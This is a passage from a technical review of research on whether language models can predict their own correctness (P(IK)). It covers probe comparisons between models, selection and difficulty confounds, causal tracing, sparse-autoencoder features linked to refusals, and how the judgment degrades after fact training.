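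The models agreed on whether they would be right for about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematics problems. On the full factual sets, only Gemma's own probes clearly outperformed the best outside probe. Gemma's activations were also usually the best outside predictor of the other models' success, so Gemma may simply represent questions better.

The researchers then scored the same probes on only the disagreement subsets. The target's own probe beat the best outside probe in all nine combinations of model and factual set, each time by a statistically significant margin. It had no advantage on mathematics.

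Ashuach and colleagues deliberately did not retrain the probes on the disagreement subsets. Within such a subset, the target is right exactly when the outsider is wrong, so a newly trained probe could detect when the outsider knows an answer and predict the opposite for the target. In the example with 100 questions, this would give a perfect score on the 20 disagreements with no information from inside the target. Training on all the questions prevents this reversal.

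### What the roughly 5% advantage measures

Ashuach and colleagues report an advantage of about 5% on factual disagreements. This isn't a gain of 0.05 in AUROC. It is the share of the distance between the best outside probe and a perfect score that the target's own probe covers:

share = (AUROC_own − AUROC_outside) / (1 − AUROC_outside).

For Gemma on TriviaQA, the gain in AUROC is 0.034 and the share is 6.8%. Dividing the gain by the share gives a remaining distance of 0.50, so the outside probe's AUROC must be about 0.50 and the own probe's about 0.53. The table applies this calculation to all nine comparisons, using results from a further analysis in which Qwen3-32B was also a possible outsider. The last two columns are approximate because the published figures are rounded.

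| Target and test set | Gain in AUROC | Share of distance | Outside AUROC | Own AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, TriviaQA | 0.034 | 6.8% | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Gemma, HotpotQA | 0.025 | 4.8% | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Gemma, Mintaka | 0.023 | 5.1% | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Llama, TriviaQA | 0.018 | 3.5% | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Llama, HotpotQA | 0.020 | 4.2% | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Llama, Mintaka | 0.032 | 6.4% | 0.50 | 0.53 |
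| Qwen2.5, TriviaQA | 0.015 | 3.4% | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Qwen2.5, HotpotQA | 0.015 | 3.4% | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Qwen2.5, Mintaka | 0.016 | 3.2% | 0.50 | 0.52 |

Even the models' own probes are barely better than chance on these questions. The scores are averages over layers, including early layers that carry little useful information. With the best layer for each probe, the gains rise to between 0.03 and 0.08, and the models' own probes reach AUROCs of about 0.53 to 0.59.

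Adding Qwen3-32B as an outsider makes the test harder, because a larger model probably represents questions better. All nine gains remain positive, but those for Gemma and Qwen2.5 on Mintaka are no longer statistically significant. When Qwen3-32B was the target, it had a significant advantage of its own on TriviaQA and HotpotQA but none on Mintaka.

### Whether disagreements are a fair test

Testing only on questions where the two models disagree puts the outside probe at a disadvantage. In the example with 100 questions, the probe that detects the outsider's success has an AUROC of 0.80 overall but 0 on the 20 disagreements, because on those questions the target fails whenever the outsider succeeds. A milder version of this effect could push an outside probe's AUROC below 0.5. The target's own probe would then appear better even if it performed at chance.

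In two rows of the table, Gemma on HotpotQA and Llama on TriviaQA, the own probe is close to 0.50 and the outside probe is slightly below it. These gains suggest that the outsider's activations contain information specific to the outsider, but they are poor evidence that the target's activations contain information specific to the target. The other seven own probes score above 0.5, as expected if the targets had a weak private signal.

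Difficulty could also raise or lower these scores, because selecting disagreements doesn't remove its influence. Suppose that at a given difficulty d, the target and the outsider succeed independently, with probabilities p(d) and q(d). Among disagreements at that difficulty, the odds that the target is the one that is right are

[p(d) / (1 − p(d))] / [q(d) / (1 − q(d))].

These odds are the same at every difficulty only if the two models' success rates decline in step as questions get harder. Otherwise, a predictor that detects only difficulty can score well above or below 0.5.

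For example, suppose the target gets 80% of 100 easy questions and 40% of 100 hard ones right, while the outsider gets 90% and 20%. The expected numbers of disagreements are:

| Questions | Only the target is right | Only the outsider is right |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8 | 18 |
| Hard | 32 | 12 |

A predictor that scores every easy question above every hard one predicts the target's success with an AUROC of 0.71 over all 200 questions. On the questions that only one of the two models gets right, its AUROC is 0.30, because most of those the target gets right are hard.

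Something similar seems to happen on MATH. The published figures imply an AUROC of about 0.66 for Gemma's own probe on the disagreements and about 0.38 for Llama's. For each model, the best outside probe scores within about 0.01 of that model's own probe. Both kinds of probe apparently detect the same property of the problems, probably their difficulty, and its relationship to success is reversed for Llama.

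Ashuach and colleagues consider the objection that the questions on which the models disagree are unusual ones near the limits of what the models know. They reply that greater difficulty should hurt own and outside probes equally, but the outside probes worsen more. This reply is incomplete because selecting questions based on the outsider's answers can by itself hurt the outside probe. Also, if one model represents difficulty better than the other, the reversal in the example could hurt that model's probe more.

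A better control would measure each question's difficulty by how many of several other models answer it correctly, then compare questions of similar difficulty on which the two models agree and disagree. If the model's own probe had an advantage only on the questions where they disagree, difficulty would be a less likely cause. Ashuach and colleagues don't report such a comparison.

Sampling more answers per question would help too. The marks come from one answer per question at temperature 0, so two models may disagree on a question that each has about an even chance of getting right. Researchers could instead select questions that one model gets right at least 80% of the time and the other at most 20%. Differences in knowledge would then account for more of the disagreements.

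### Why facts and mathematics might differ

Whether a model knows a fact depends partly on whether its training text contained that fact, and a second model can't infer this from the question. The difficulty of a mathematics problem depends more on its structure, which any capable model can represent. This would explain why Ashuach and colleagues found an advantage only for factual questions.

MATH supports this better than GSM1K, whose disagreement subsets have only 142 to 216 problems and so give imprecise results. The MATH subsets have over 2,500 problems, and probes on a model's own activations still had no advantage. Lugoloobi and colleagues' probes predicted a model's failures on contest problems better than human difficulty scores did, but the MATH result suggests that probes on another model's activations might have done as well.

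In another experiment, Ashuach and colleagues reduced each question to a list of its names and nouns, gave the list to the model, and trained a probe on the resulting activations. On the three factual sets, this probe kept 54% to 75% of the original probe's improvement over chance. On GSM1K, where the names and nouns reveal little about the calculation, its AUROC was about 0.49. Familiar names therefore account for much of the signal on factual questions, and names that only some models know could produce the small private advantage.

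### Recalling something that isn't true

A signal specific to one model may still not show whether that model's answer is true. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue that activations mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something about the subject. They had Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B complete factual sentences such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of".

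For each wrong answer, the researchers blocked the model's attention to the subject's name and measured how much the output probabilities changed. A large change means the answer depended on the name. For example, a model might say that Obama was born in Chicago because it strongly associates him with that city. A small change means the answer was closer to a generic guess. They set the boundary between large and small at the average change for correct answers.

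They then tested how well several signals separated correct answers from each kind of error. The table gives AUROCs for Llama.

| Signal | Errors that depend on the name | Errors closer to a generic guess |
|---|---|---|
| Activations at the subject's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Activations at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |

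Page views identified generic guesses almost as well as the activations did. This supports the difficulty explanation, since a subject's number of page views is the same whichever model answers. Page views didn't help identify errors that depended on the name, because those errors mostly concern well-known subjects. The activations still had an AUROC of up to 0.69 on these errors, so they contain some information that page views don't.

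A high overall AUROC can hide a probe's poor performance on errors about famous subjects. Only 1,406 of Llama's 8,787 errors (16%) depended strongly on the name, so a probe with an AUROC of 0.69 on those errors and 0.93 on the rest would have an overall AUROC of 0.89.

Cheang and colleagues also trained Llama to decline questions. After training, the model declined 82% of new questions that led to generic guesses, but only 33% of those that led to errors based on the name, even when they trained it on errors of that kind.

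Correct answers and name-based errors are similar partly because of how Cheang and colleagues sorted the errors. They classed an error as name-based if it depended on the name at least as much as the average correct answer did. They acknowledge that this contributes to the similarity in their attention measurements, but they also found similarities in other measurements that they hadn't used for sorting.

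They didn't test whether another model's activations would work as well, so their study doesn't measure privileged access. Their results are compatible with the small advantage that Ashuach and colleagues found. One model may strongly associate Obama with Chicago while another doesn't, and a probe could detect this association only in the activations of the model that has it. The probe would then wrongly give a high P(IK) to the question about his birthplace. Recall still predicts success because most of what models recall about well-known subjects is correct.

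### Self-prediction beyond right and wrong

Researchers also disagree about whether models have privileged access to other facts about themselves. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Looking Inward*, trained models to predict features of their own replies, such as the second character or whether a number would be even. They then trained a different model on the same replies.

Each model usually predicted its own replies better than the other model did. Llama 70B predicted its own replies correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 31.8% of the time. On GPT-4o's replies, GPT-4o was right 49.4% of the time and Llama 36.6%. More training didn't close the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples.

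This advantage of 13 to 17 percentage points is much more convincing than anything in the P(IK) studies, and it appears whichever of the two models is being predicted. Question difficulty is also a less plausible explanation here, because the models predict what a reply will be, not whether it will be correct. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model may internally work out its reply and then extract the requested feature. The method failed on features that depend on longer replies, such as the name of a story's main character. If P(IK) relied on the same process, it would work better for short factual answers than for long solutions, but no one has shown that it does.

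Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, found no such advantage in 21 open models. They asked each model which of two sentences was more grammatical and compared its reply with the probabilities it assigned to the sentences. A model's replies matched its own probabilities somewhat better than they matched those of very different models, but they matched those of near-identical models, such as versions trained from a different random starting point, just as well.

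Song and colleagues argue that Binder and colleagues didn't control for how similar the models were. A model is always most similar to itself, so it could predict its own behavior better than another model could, even without special access. Binder and colleagues' models were poor at predicting themselves until the researchers trained them to do it, whereas Song and colleagues used no such training. Song and colleagues' result therefore doesn't rule out that training could produce an advantage.

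The same control would be valuable for P(IK). Researchers could pretrain two copies of model B on the same text from different random starting points, then have each predict its own success and the other's. If each copy predicted the other's success as accurately as its own, the advantage found in 2022 would come from training on the same text and would not require access to the model's own state.

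### Three claims that require different evidence

The weakest claim is that a model can predict its own success. A good AUROC on the model's own graded answers is enough to support this claim, and the evidence is strong for familiar kinds of question. The claim is true even if the predictor has learned only which questions are hard. Predicting success may be all a user needs when deciding which answers to check.

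Testing whether a model predicts its own success better than an outsider requires a comparison with a second model trained on the same correctness labels. For factual questions, the evidence points to a small advantage for the model itself, about 0.01 in AUROC on ordinary test sets and somewhat more on disagreements when the best layers are used. The selection problems make the second figure hard to interpret. For mathematics, comparisons so far show no advantage.

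A model could predict its own correctness better than a second model does without reading its own state, by relying on its familiarity with the text it was trained on. In probe studies, the researchers' classifier reads the activations, and anyone with access to them could train the same probe. A good score therefore shows that the activations contain information about whether the model knows the answer, but not that the model uses it. A more direct test is to change what a model knows and see whether its P(IK) changes too.

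## Where the signal sits in the network and whether it follows new knowledge

Before testing whether P(IK) follows new knowledge, it helps to know where in the network the signal appears and whether it affects the model's replies.

### From early layers to the middle

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained their difference-of-means probe separately at many layers of each model, using trivia questions set aside for choosing a layer. Probes on early layers ranked questions poorly. AUROC levelled off around the middle of the network, and the best layer was usually between there and the output.

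Part of this delay occurs because the probe reads only the last token of the prompt, and it takes the network several layers to move information there from the rest of the question. A probe on early layers would probably predict most properties of a question poorly, including how hard it is for other models. The layer curve therefore shows at which layer the information reaches the last token, but not whether that information is self-knowledge.

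Signals about a finished answer appear in a different place. Kumaran and colleagues found one at the line break just after the answer, in the middle to upper layers. When they corrupted the information about the answer, restoring the activations at this position recovered the model's ability to detect its errors. A P(IK) predictor can't use this signal because it makes its prediction before the answer exists.

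### Restoring one layer at a time

To find out which layers the yes/no judgment depends on, Fu and colleagues used causal tracing, a method that other researchers had developed to locate stored facts in GPT models. It requires three runs of the same question:

1. The model reads the question and the request for a yes/no judgment, and the researchers record its activations.
2. They corrupt the name of the question's subject, which disrupts the judgment.
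3. They keep the name corrupted but put back the original activations at one layer, and check how much of the original judgment returns.

They repeat the third run for each layer. One way to express the result is

recovered share = (J_restored − J_corrupted) / (J_original − J_corrupted),

where J is the yes/no score. If J is 0.9 originally, 0.3 with the name corrupted and 0.75 after restoring one layer, that layer recovers 75% of the judgment.

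In Qwen2.5 models of six sizes, the recovery was strongest about two thirds of the way through the network. Fu and colleagues tried six wordings of the judgment request on the same 40 questions with the 7-billion-parameter model, and the recovery always peaked at layer 20 or 21 of 28. The earlier work on GPT models had located stored facts about one third of the way through. Fu and colleagues take this difference as a sign that judging whether the model knows a fact isn't part of recalling it.

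The comparison is weaker than it looks. Restoring the question's own tokens helped most in the early and middle layers, while the late recovery came from the tokens between the question and the reply. A language model computes its next token from the activations at the end of the prompt, so restoring late layers there should help recover almost any output, including a factual answer. A fairer test would trace the answer and the judgment in the same model, at the same tokens.

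In the 14-billion-parameter model, the late signal also appeared whether or not the judgment was right. Fu and colleagues show cases of "yes" and "no" judgments for both right and wrong answers, but at most three examples of each combination. They acknowledge that the signal's location depends on the prompt, the tokens and the kind of corruption, and that tracing doesn't establish a single place where the judgment is made.

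Weight changes during training give some independent support for the separation. Training the 7-billion-parameter model on facts changed the weights most in the early and middle layers, while training it on judgments changed them mainly in the late layers.

### "I don't know" replies and familiar names

The questions that scored lowest on Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' probe tended to be those that models answered with "I don't know", even though the prompt urged them to give an answer in a fixed format. For example, Mistral 7B said it didn't know when Victoria, a member of a German royal family, was born, and this question had one of the lowest scores. But models didn't respond this way to every low-scoring question. Mistral 7B correctly gave 1948 as the birth year of the actor Jim Carter, though that question also scored very low.

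This link is only a correlation, since an unfamiliar name could lower the score and separately cause the reply. To test for a causal role, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for directions in the activations that respond to known or unknown names, and then changed the activations along them. They used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a model's activations x as

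x ≈ b + Σ aⱼdⱼ.

Each dⱼ is a learned direction, called a feature, and aⱼ is how active it is. Only a few of the many features are active at once, so researchers can often work out what each one responds to.

The researchers asked two Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, counted it as unknown if the model got every fact wrong, and discarded the rest. They compared how often each feature was active on known and unknown names, scored it by the category where it separated them least, and chose the features with the highest scores. One chosen feature responds to the film title "12 Angry Men", and another to the invented title "20 Angry Men". In the smaller model, which has 26 layers, these features were clearest from about layer 9.

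Ferrando and colleagues then strengthened each feature by adding a multiple of its direction to the activations at the end of the name and in the tokens after the question. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the 2-billion-parameter chat model decline nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names. It could also make the model decline a question about a famous basketball player. Removing the "unknown" direction from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals. Strengthening the "known" feature reduced refusals slightly, and in one example it made the model invent facts about a player who doesn't exist.

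The features came from the version of the model without chat training, so chat training seems to have connected refusals to a signal that already existed. When the researchers asked the model "Are you sure you know" a given player or film, strengthening either feature also moved the balance between "yes" and "no" in the expected direction, although the "known" feature had a small effect.

The intervention added a large vector, about twice as long as the original activations. The size of this disturbance alone doesn't explain the refusals, because strengthening random features as a control did not have the same effect. The intervention's effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

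The features may also affect recall. Parts of the network that fetch facts about a name pay less attention to the name when the model doesn't know it, and strengthening the "unknown" feature reduced this attention even for known names. If the features help determine whether the model looks up a fact, they would also predict whether it answers correctly.

A model can recognise a name without knowing the answer to a particular question about it. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features that promote declining a question are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper that he didn't write. His name had partly activated the familiarity features, and the model declined once those familiarity features were suppressed strongly enough.

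Ferrando and colleagues found a feature closer to P(IK) in an older 2-billion-parameter Gemma chat model. They read it at the end of the prompt and excluded questions the model declined to answer. The feature separated questions the model went on to answer correctly from those it got wrong with an AUROC of 0.732. In ordinary text, it activates on phrases such as "the cause of the fire remains under investigation".

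### Teaching the model new facts

If a yes/no judgment reflects the model's current knowledge, it should remain accurate after the model learns new facts. Fu and colleagues trained seven models on trivia answers and measured J again, then trained them further on judgments of their own answers. The later values in the table are the starting values plus the reported changes.

| Model | Accuracy gain from fact training | AUROC before | AUROC after fact training | AUROC after judgment training as well |
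|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 2 points | 0.519 | 0.503 | 0.730 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 6 points | 0.529 | 0.494 | 0.777 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 12 points | 0.739 | 0.519 | 0.790 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7 points | 0.724 | 0.682 | 0.824 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 6 points | 0.762 | 0.766 | 0.830 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 4 points | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.839 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2 points | 0.672 | 0.634 | 0.735 |

Accuracy rose in every model, while AUROC fell in six of the seven. The two smallest models had almost no ranking ability to begin with. Some of the other falls are small enough to be due to chance, but the 3-billion-parameter model's fall of 0.220 is too large for that. In a second run with stricter marking, AUROC fell from 0.724 to 0.519 for this model and from 0.735 to 0.592 for the 7-billion-parameter model, and again rose slightly for the 14-billion-parameter model. The evidence for a large loss is therefore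 strongest in the middle of the size range.

Fact training probably disturbed the 3-billion-parameter model's judgment rather than just leaving it out of date. Before the training, the model gave both a J above 0.5 and a right answer on about 12% of all questions. Afterwards it did so on only about 7%, even though it was right more often overall. The scores themselves probably changed, because if every J had stayed the same, the model would have had to start getting more than two fifths of the original 12% wrong while learning the answers to many other questions.

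Fact training can also damage much more than the judgment. In their main experiment, Fu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 5,000 trivia questions. Its accuracy rose from 68% to 87% on those questions but fell from 67% to 55% on held-out ones. On the held-out questions, the AUROC of J fell from 0.688 to 0.519. The AUROC of the probability of the answer's own tokens, which involves no yes/no judgment, fell almost as low, from 0.730 to 0.541. In a related experiment, the same kind of training reduced accuracy on GSM8K from 80% to 37%. So a poor judgment in such a model is weak evidence about how the judgment normally works.

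MEMIT, a method that edits chosen facts directly in a model's weights, is less destructive. After Fu and colleagues used it to change 200 facts, accuracy on them rose from 3.5% to 64%, and held-out accuracy hardly changed. AUROC on the edited facts fell from 0.594 to 0.553, but this fall means little because the model had answered only seven of the questions correctly before the edit, which gives the earlier AUROC a standard error of about 0.11. The AUROC after the edit is only slightly above chance, so there is little sign that J separated successful edits from failed ones.

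Training a model to give answers it doesn't know may contribute to the problem by teaching it to answer regardless of what it knows. *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) compared ways to limit training answers to what the original model already knew. The best method kept only claims the model could recall consistently. It reduced false claims the most and improved the model's refusals on a test of unknown questions. However, it can't be used to teach new facts, because it removes the claims the model doesn't know.

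### Tuning on human feedback

Most chat models have also gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards replies that people prefer. Kadavath and colleagues cautioned that this training can leave a model's probabilities poorly calibrated, but found that a change of temperature could correct them. For two options with a logit z between them, the correction is

p = σ(z/T).

At a temperature T of 2, a probability of 0.99 becomes 0.91 and one of 0.9 becomes 0.75.

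Their result was about the probabilities models give to answers, not P(IK). The same correction could reduce overconfidence in J, but it couldn't reverse the loss of ranking that Fu and colleagues found after fact training.

### Training the judgment across checkpoints

To fix this, Fu and colleagues first teach the model facts more gently. They sample 32 replies to each question, replace only the words that give a wrong answer, and train the model only on the answer. They save copies of the model, called checkpoints, during training.

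They then mark each checkpoint's answers and train a separate adapter to predict the marks. The adapter is the same for every checkpoint, and its loss is the average over all N questions and all T + 1 checkpoints:

L = (1 / (N(T + 1))) × Σ_q Σ_t ℓ(q, t).

Here ℓ(q, t) is the usual cross-entropy between J and whether checkpoint t answered question q correctly.

Using several checkpoints makes it harder for the adapter to succeed by memorising questions. Suppose the model gets a question wrong at the first two of five checkpoints and right at the other three. A predictor that uses only the question's text must return the same J at every checkpoint. The best value is 0.6, which gives an average loss of 0.67. A predictor that also uses each checkpoint's activations could return a low J for the first two and a high J for the rest, with a loss close to zero.

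In a final stage, reinforcement learning trains the model to write brief reasoning, make the judgment, and then either answer or explain why it can't. The reward is 2 for a right answer after a "yes", −2 for a wrong answer after an unjustified "yes", and 0.5 for a valid explanation after a justified "no". Because the model reasons before it judges, the judgment is no longer strictly P(IK).

The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 held-out trivia questions.

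| Training so far | Accuracy | AUROC | J above 0.5 when the answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.2% | 0.688 | 68% |
| Gentler fact training | 67.9% | 0.603 | 60% |
| Judgment training across checkpoints | 69.9% | 0.770 | 48% |
| Reinforcement learning | 69.2% | 0.809 | 43% |

The gentler fact training raised accuracy on the taught questions to 97% and hardly changed it on held-out ones, yet AUROC on the held-out questions fell by 0.085. This is better evidence that judgments are fragile than the result of the more damaging training. Judgment training across checkpoints then raised AUROC by more than the fact training had lowered it. Four runs of this judgment training gave an average AUROC of 0.777 (standard deviation 0.009). Their average accuracy was 67.5%, so the apparent gain in held-out accuracy is mostly chance.

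With the remedy, the model's judgment is no better than what the best alternative achieves on an unchanged model. That alternative is EliCal, an existing adapter trained to express confidence. It reached an AUROC of 0.810 on the original model but lowered accuracy to 62%.

The improvement carried over to three other sets of factual questions without further training. SelfAware includes unanswerable questions, and Fu and colleagues counted any answer to those as wrong.

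| Test set | AUROC, original model | AUROC, ordinary fact training | AUROC, full remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SelfAware | 0.768 | 0.569 | 0.810 |
| Natural Questions | 0.665 | 0.571 | 0.733 |
| WebQuestions | 0.597 | 0.519 | 0.644 |

Repeating the whole procedure with Natural Questions as the training set gave a much smaller gain. AUROC on held-out questions was 0.629 for the original model, 0.585 after ordinary fact training and 0.647 with the remedy.

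Fu and colleagues also taught the model three batches of facts in succession. They compared a judgment adapter trained only after the first batch with one retrained after every batch.

| After batch | AUROC, left alone | AUROC, retrained | J above 0.5 when wrong, left alone | J above 0.5 when wrong, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.798 | 0.798 | 46% | 46% |
| 2 | 0.776 | 0.800 | 69% | 20% |
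| 3 | 0.754 | 0.797 | 75% | 20% |

The adapter that was not retrained still ranked questions fairly well after two more batches, but a cut-off of 0.5 became almost useless for catching wrong answers. As with unfamiliar kinds of question, the probabilities became unreliable before the ranking did. Anyone who regularly updates a model would need to adjust the cut-off after each update and retrain the predictor once the ranking gets worse.

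### Stale cues and self-knowledge

These results fit better with J relying on learned cues, such as how familiar a name is, than with J directly measuring what a model currently knows. A direct measurement would not need correcting after each update, but what the cues indicate can change when training changes the activations.

Fu and colleagues found more direct evidence of such cues in their trained judgment. They selected 1,149 trivia questions that the model had almost no chance of answering correctly, since all 16 of its sampled answers were wrong. The average J was 0.41 when the most common wrong answer made up less than about a fifth of the samples, and 0.81 when it made up more than four fifths.

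Text placed before a question had a similar effect. The table gives average results for 1,460 questions, after Fu and colleagues removed any added text that contained the answer.

| Added text | Average J | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 40.8% |
| Unrelated words | 0.18 | 42.4% |
| Related words | 0.67 | 47.8% |
| Correct related sentences | 0.68 | 51.0% |
| Incorrect related sentences | 0.77 | 39.7% |

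Incorrect sentences on the right subject raised J more than correct ones did, even though accuracy fell slightly. Unrelated words lowered J by 0.42, while accuracy rose slightly. The judgment evidently depends much more on whether related material is available than on whether it is true. Fu and colleagues didn't run the same tests on the original model, so their training may have created some of this sensitivity.

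A model that relies on cues may still have self-knowledge. Fu and colleagues cite the psychologist Asher Koriat, who argued that people also infer whether they know something from whatever comes to mind, without inspecting the memory itself. A cue that depends on what a particular model has learned carries information about that model, but the information is indirect and can become misleading after an update.

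The relevant information may also remain in the network when the model's judgment fails. *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know* (2025) describes models that made up more answers after fine-tuning on question answering. Probes on the fine-tuned models could still separate questions the models knew the answers to from questions they didn't. The paper concludes that fine-tuning had probably damaged how the models express what they don't know, not the underlying signal. But a newly trained probe could also succeed by learning which questions are hard, since fine-tuning doesn't change a question's difficulty.

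Gottesman and Geva trained a probe to estimate how much a model knows about a person or place from the model's activations on the name alone. They report that the probe's estimates changed when further training changed the model's knowledge. This is stronger evidence that activations can follow new knowledge, because the name is the same before and after training. The result is compatible with Fu and colleagues' if the activations change with the model's knowledge but the model doesn't use them well when it replies yes or no.

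A cleaner test would make two copies of a model and teach them different facts of equal difficulty. Copy A learns set a, copy B learns set b, and both use a predictor trained beforehand. With P_A(a) as the average P(IK) that copy A's predictor gives to set a, the effect of new knowledge is

D = ½ [P_A(a) − P_B(a) + P_B(b) − P_A(b)].

Both copies see the same questions, so general difficulty cancels out. Any overall rise in confidence from the training also cancels out. If P_A(a) is 0.7, P_B(a) is 0.5, P_B(b) is 0.8 and P_A(b) is 0.6, then D is 0.2. If each copy's accuracy is 0.6 higher on the facts it learned, the predictor reflects a third of that difference.

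A positive D could still come from names that became more familiar during training. To check, researchers could also ask questions about the same people and places whose answers neither copy learned. If P(IK) rose just as much for those questions, the predictor would be responding to the names, not the new facts.
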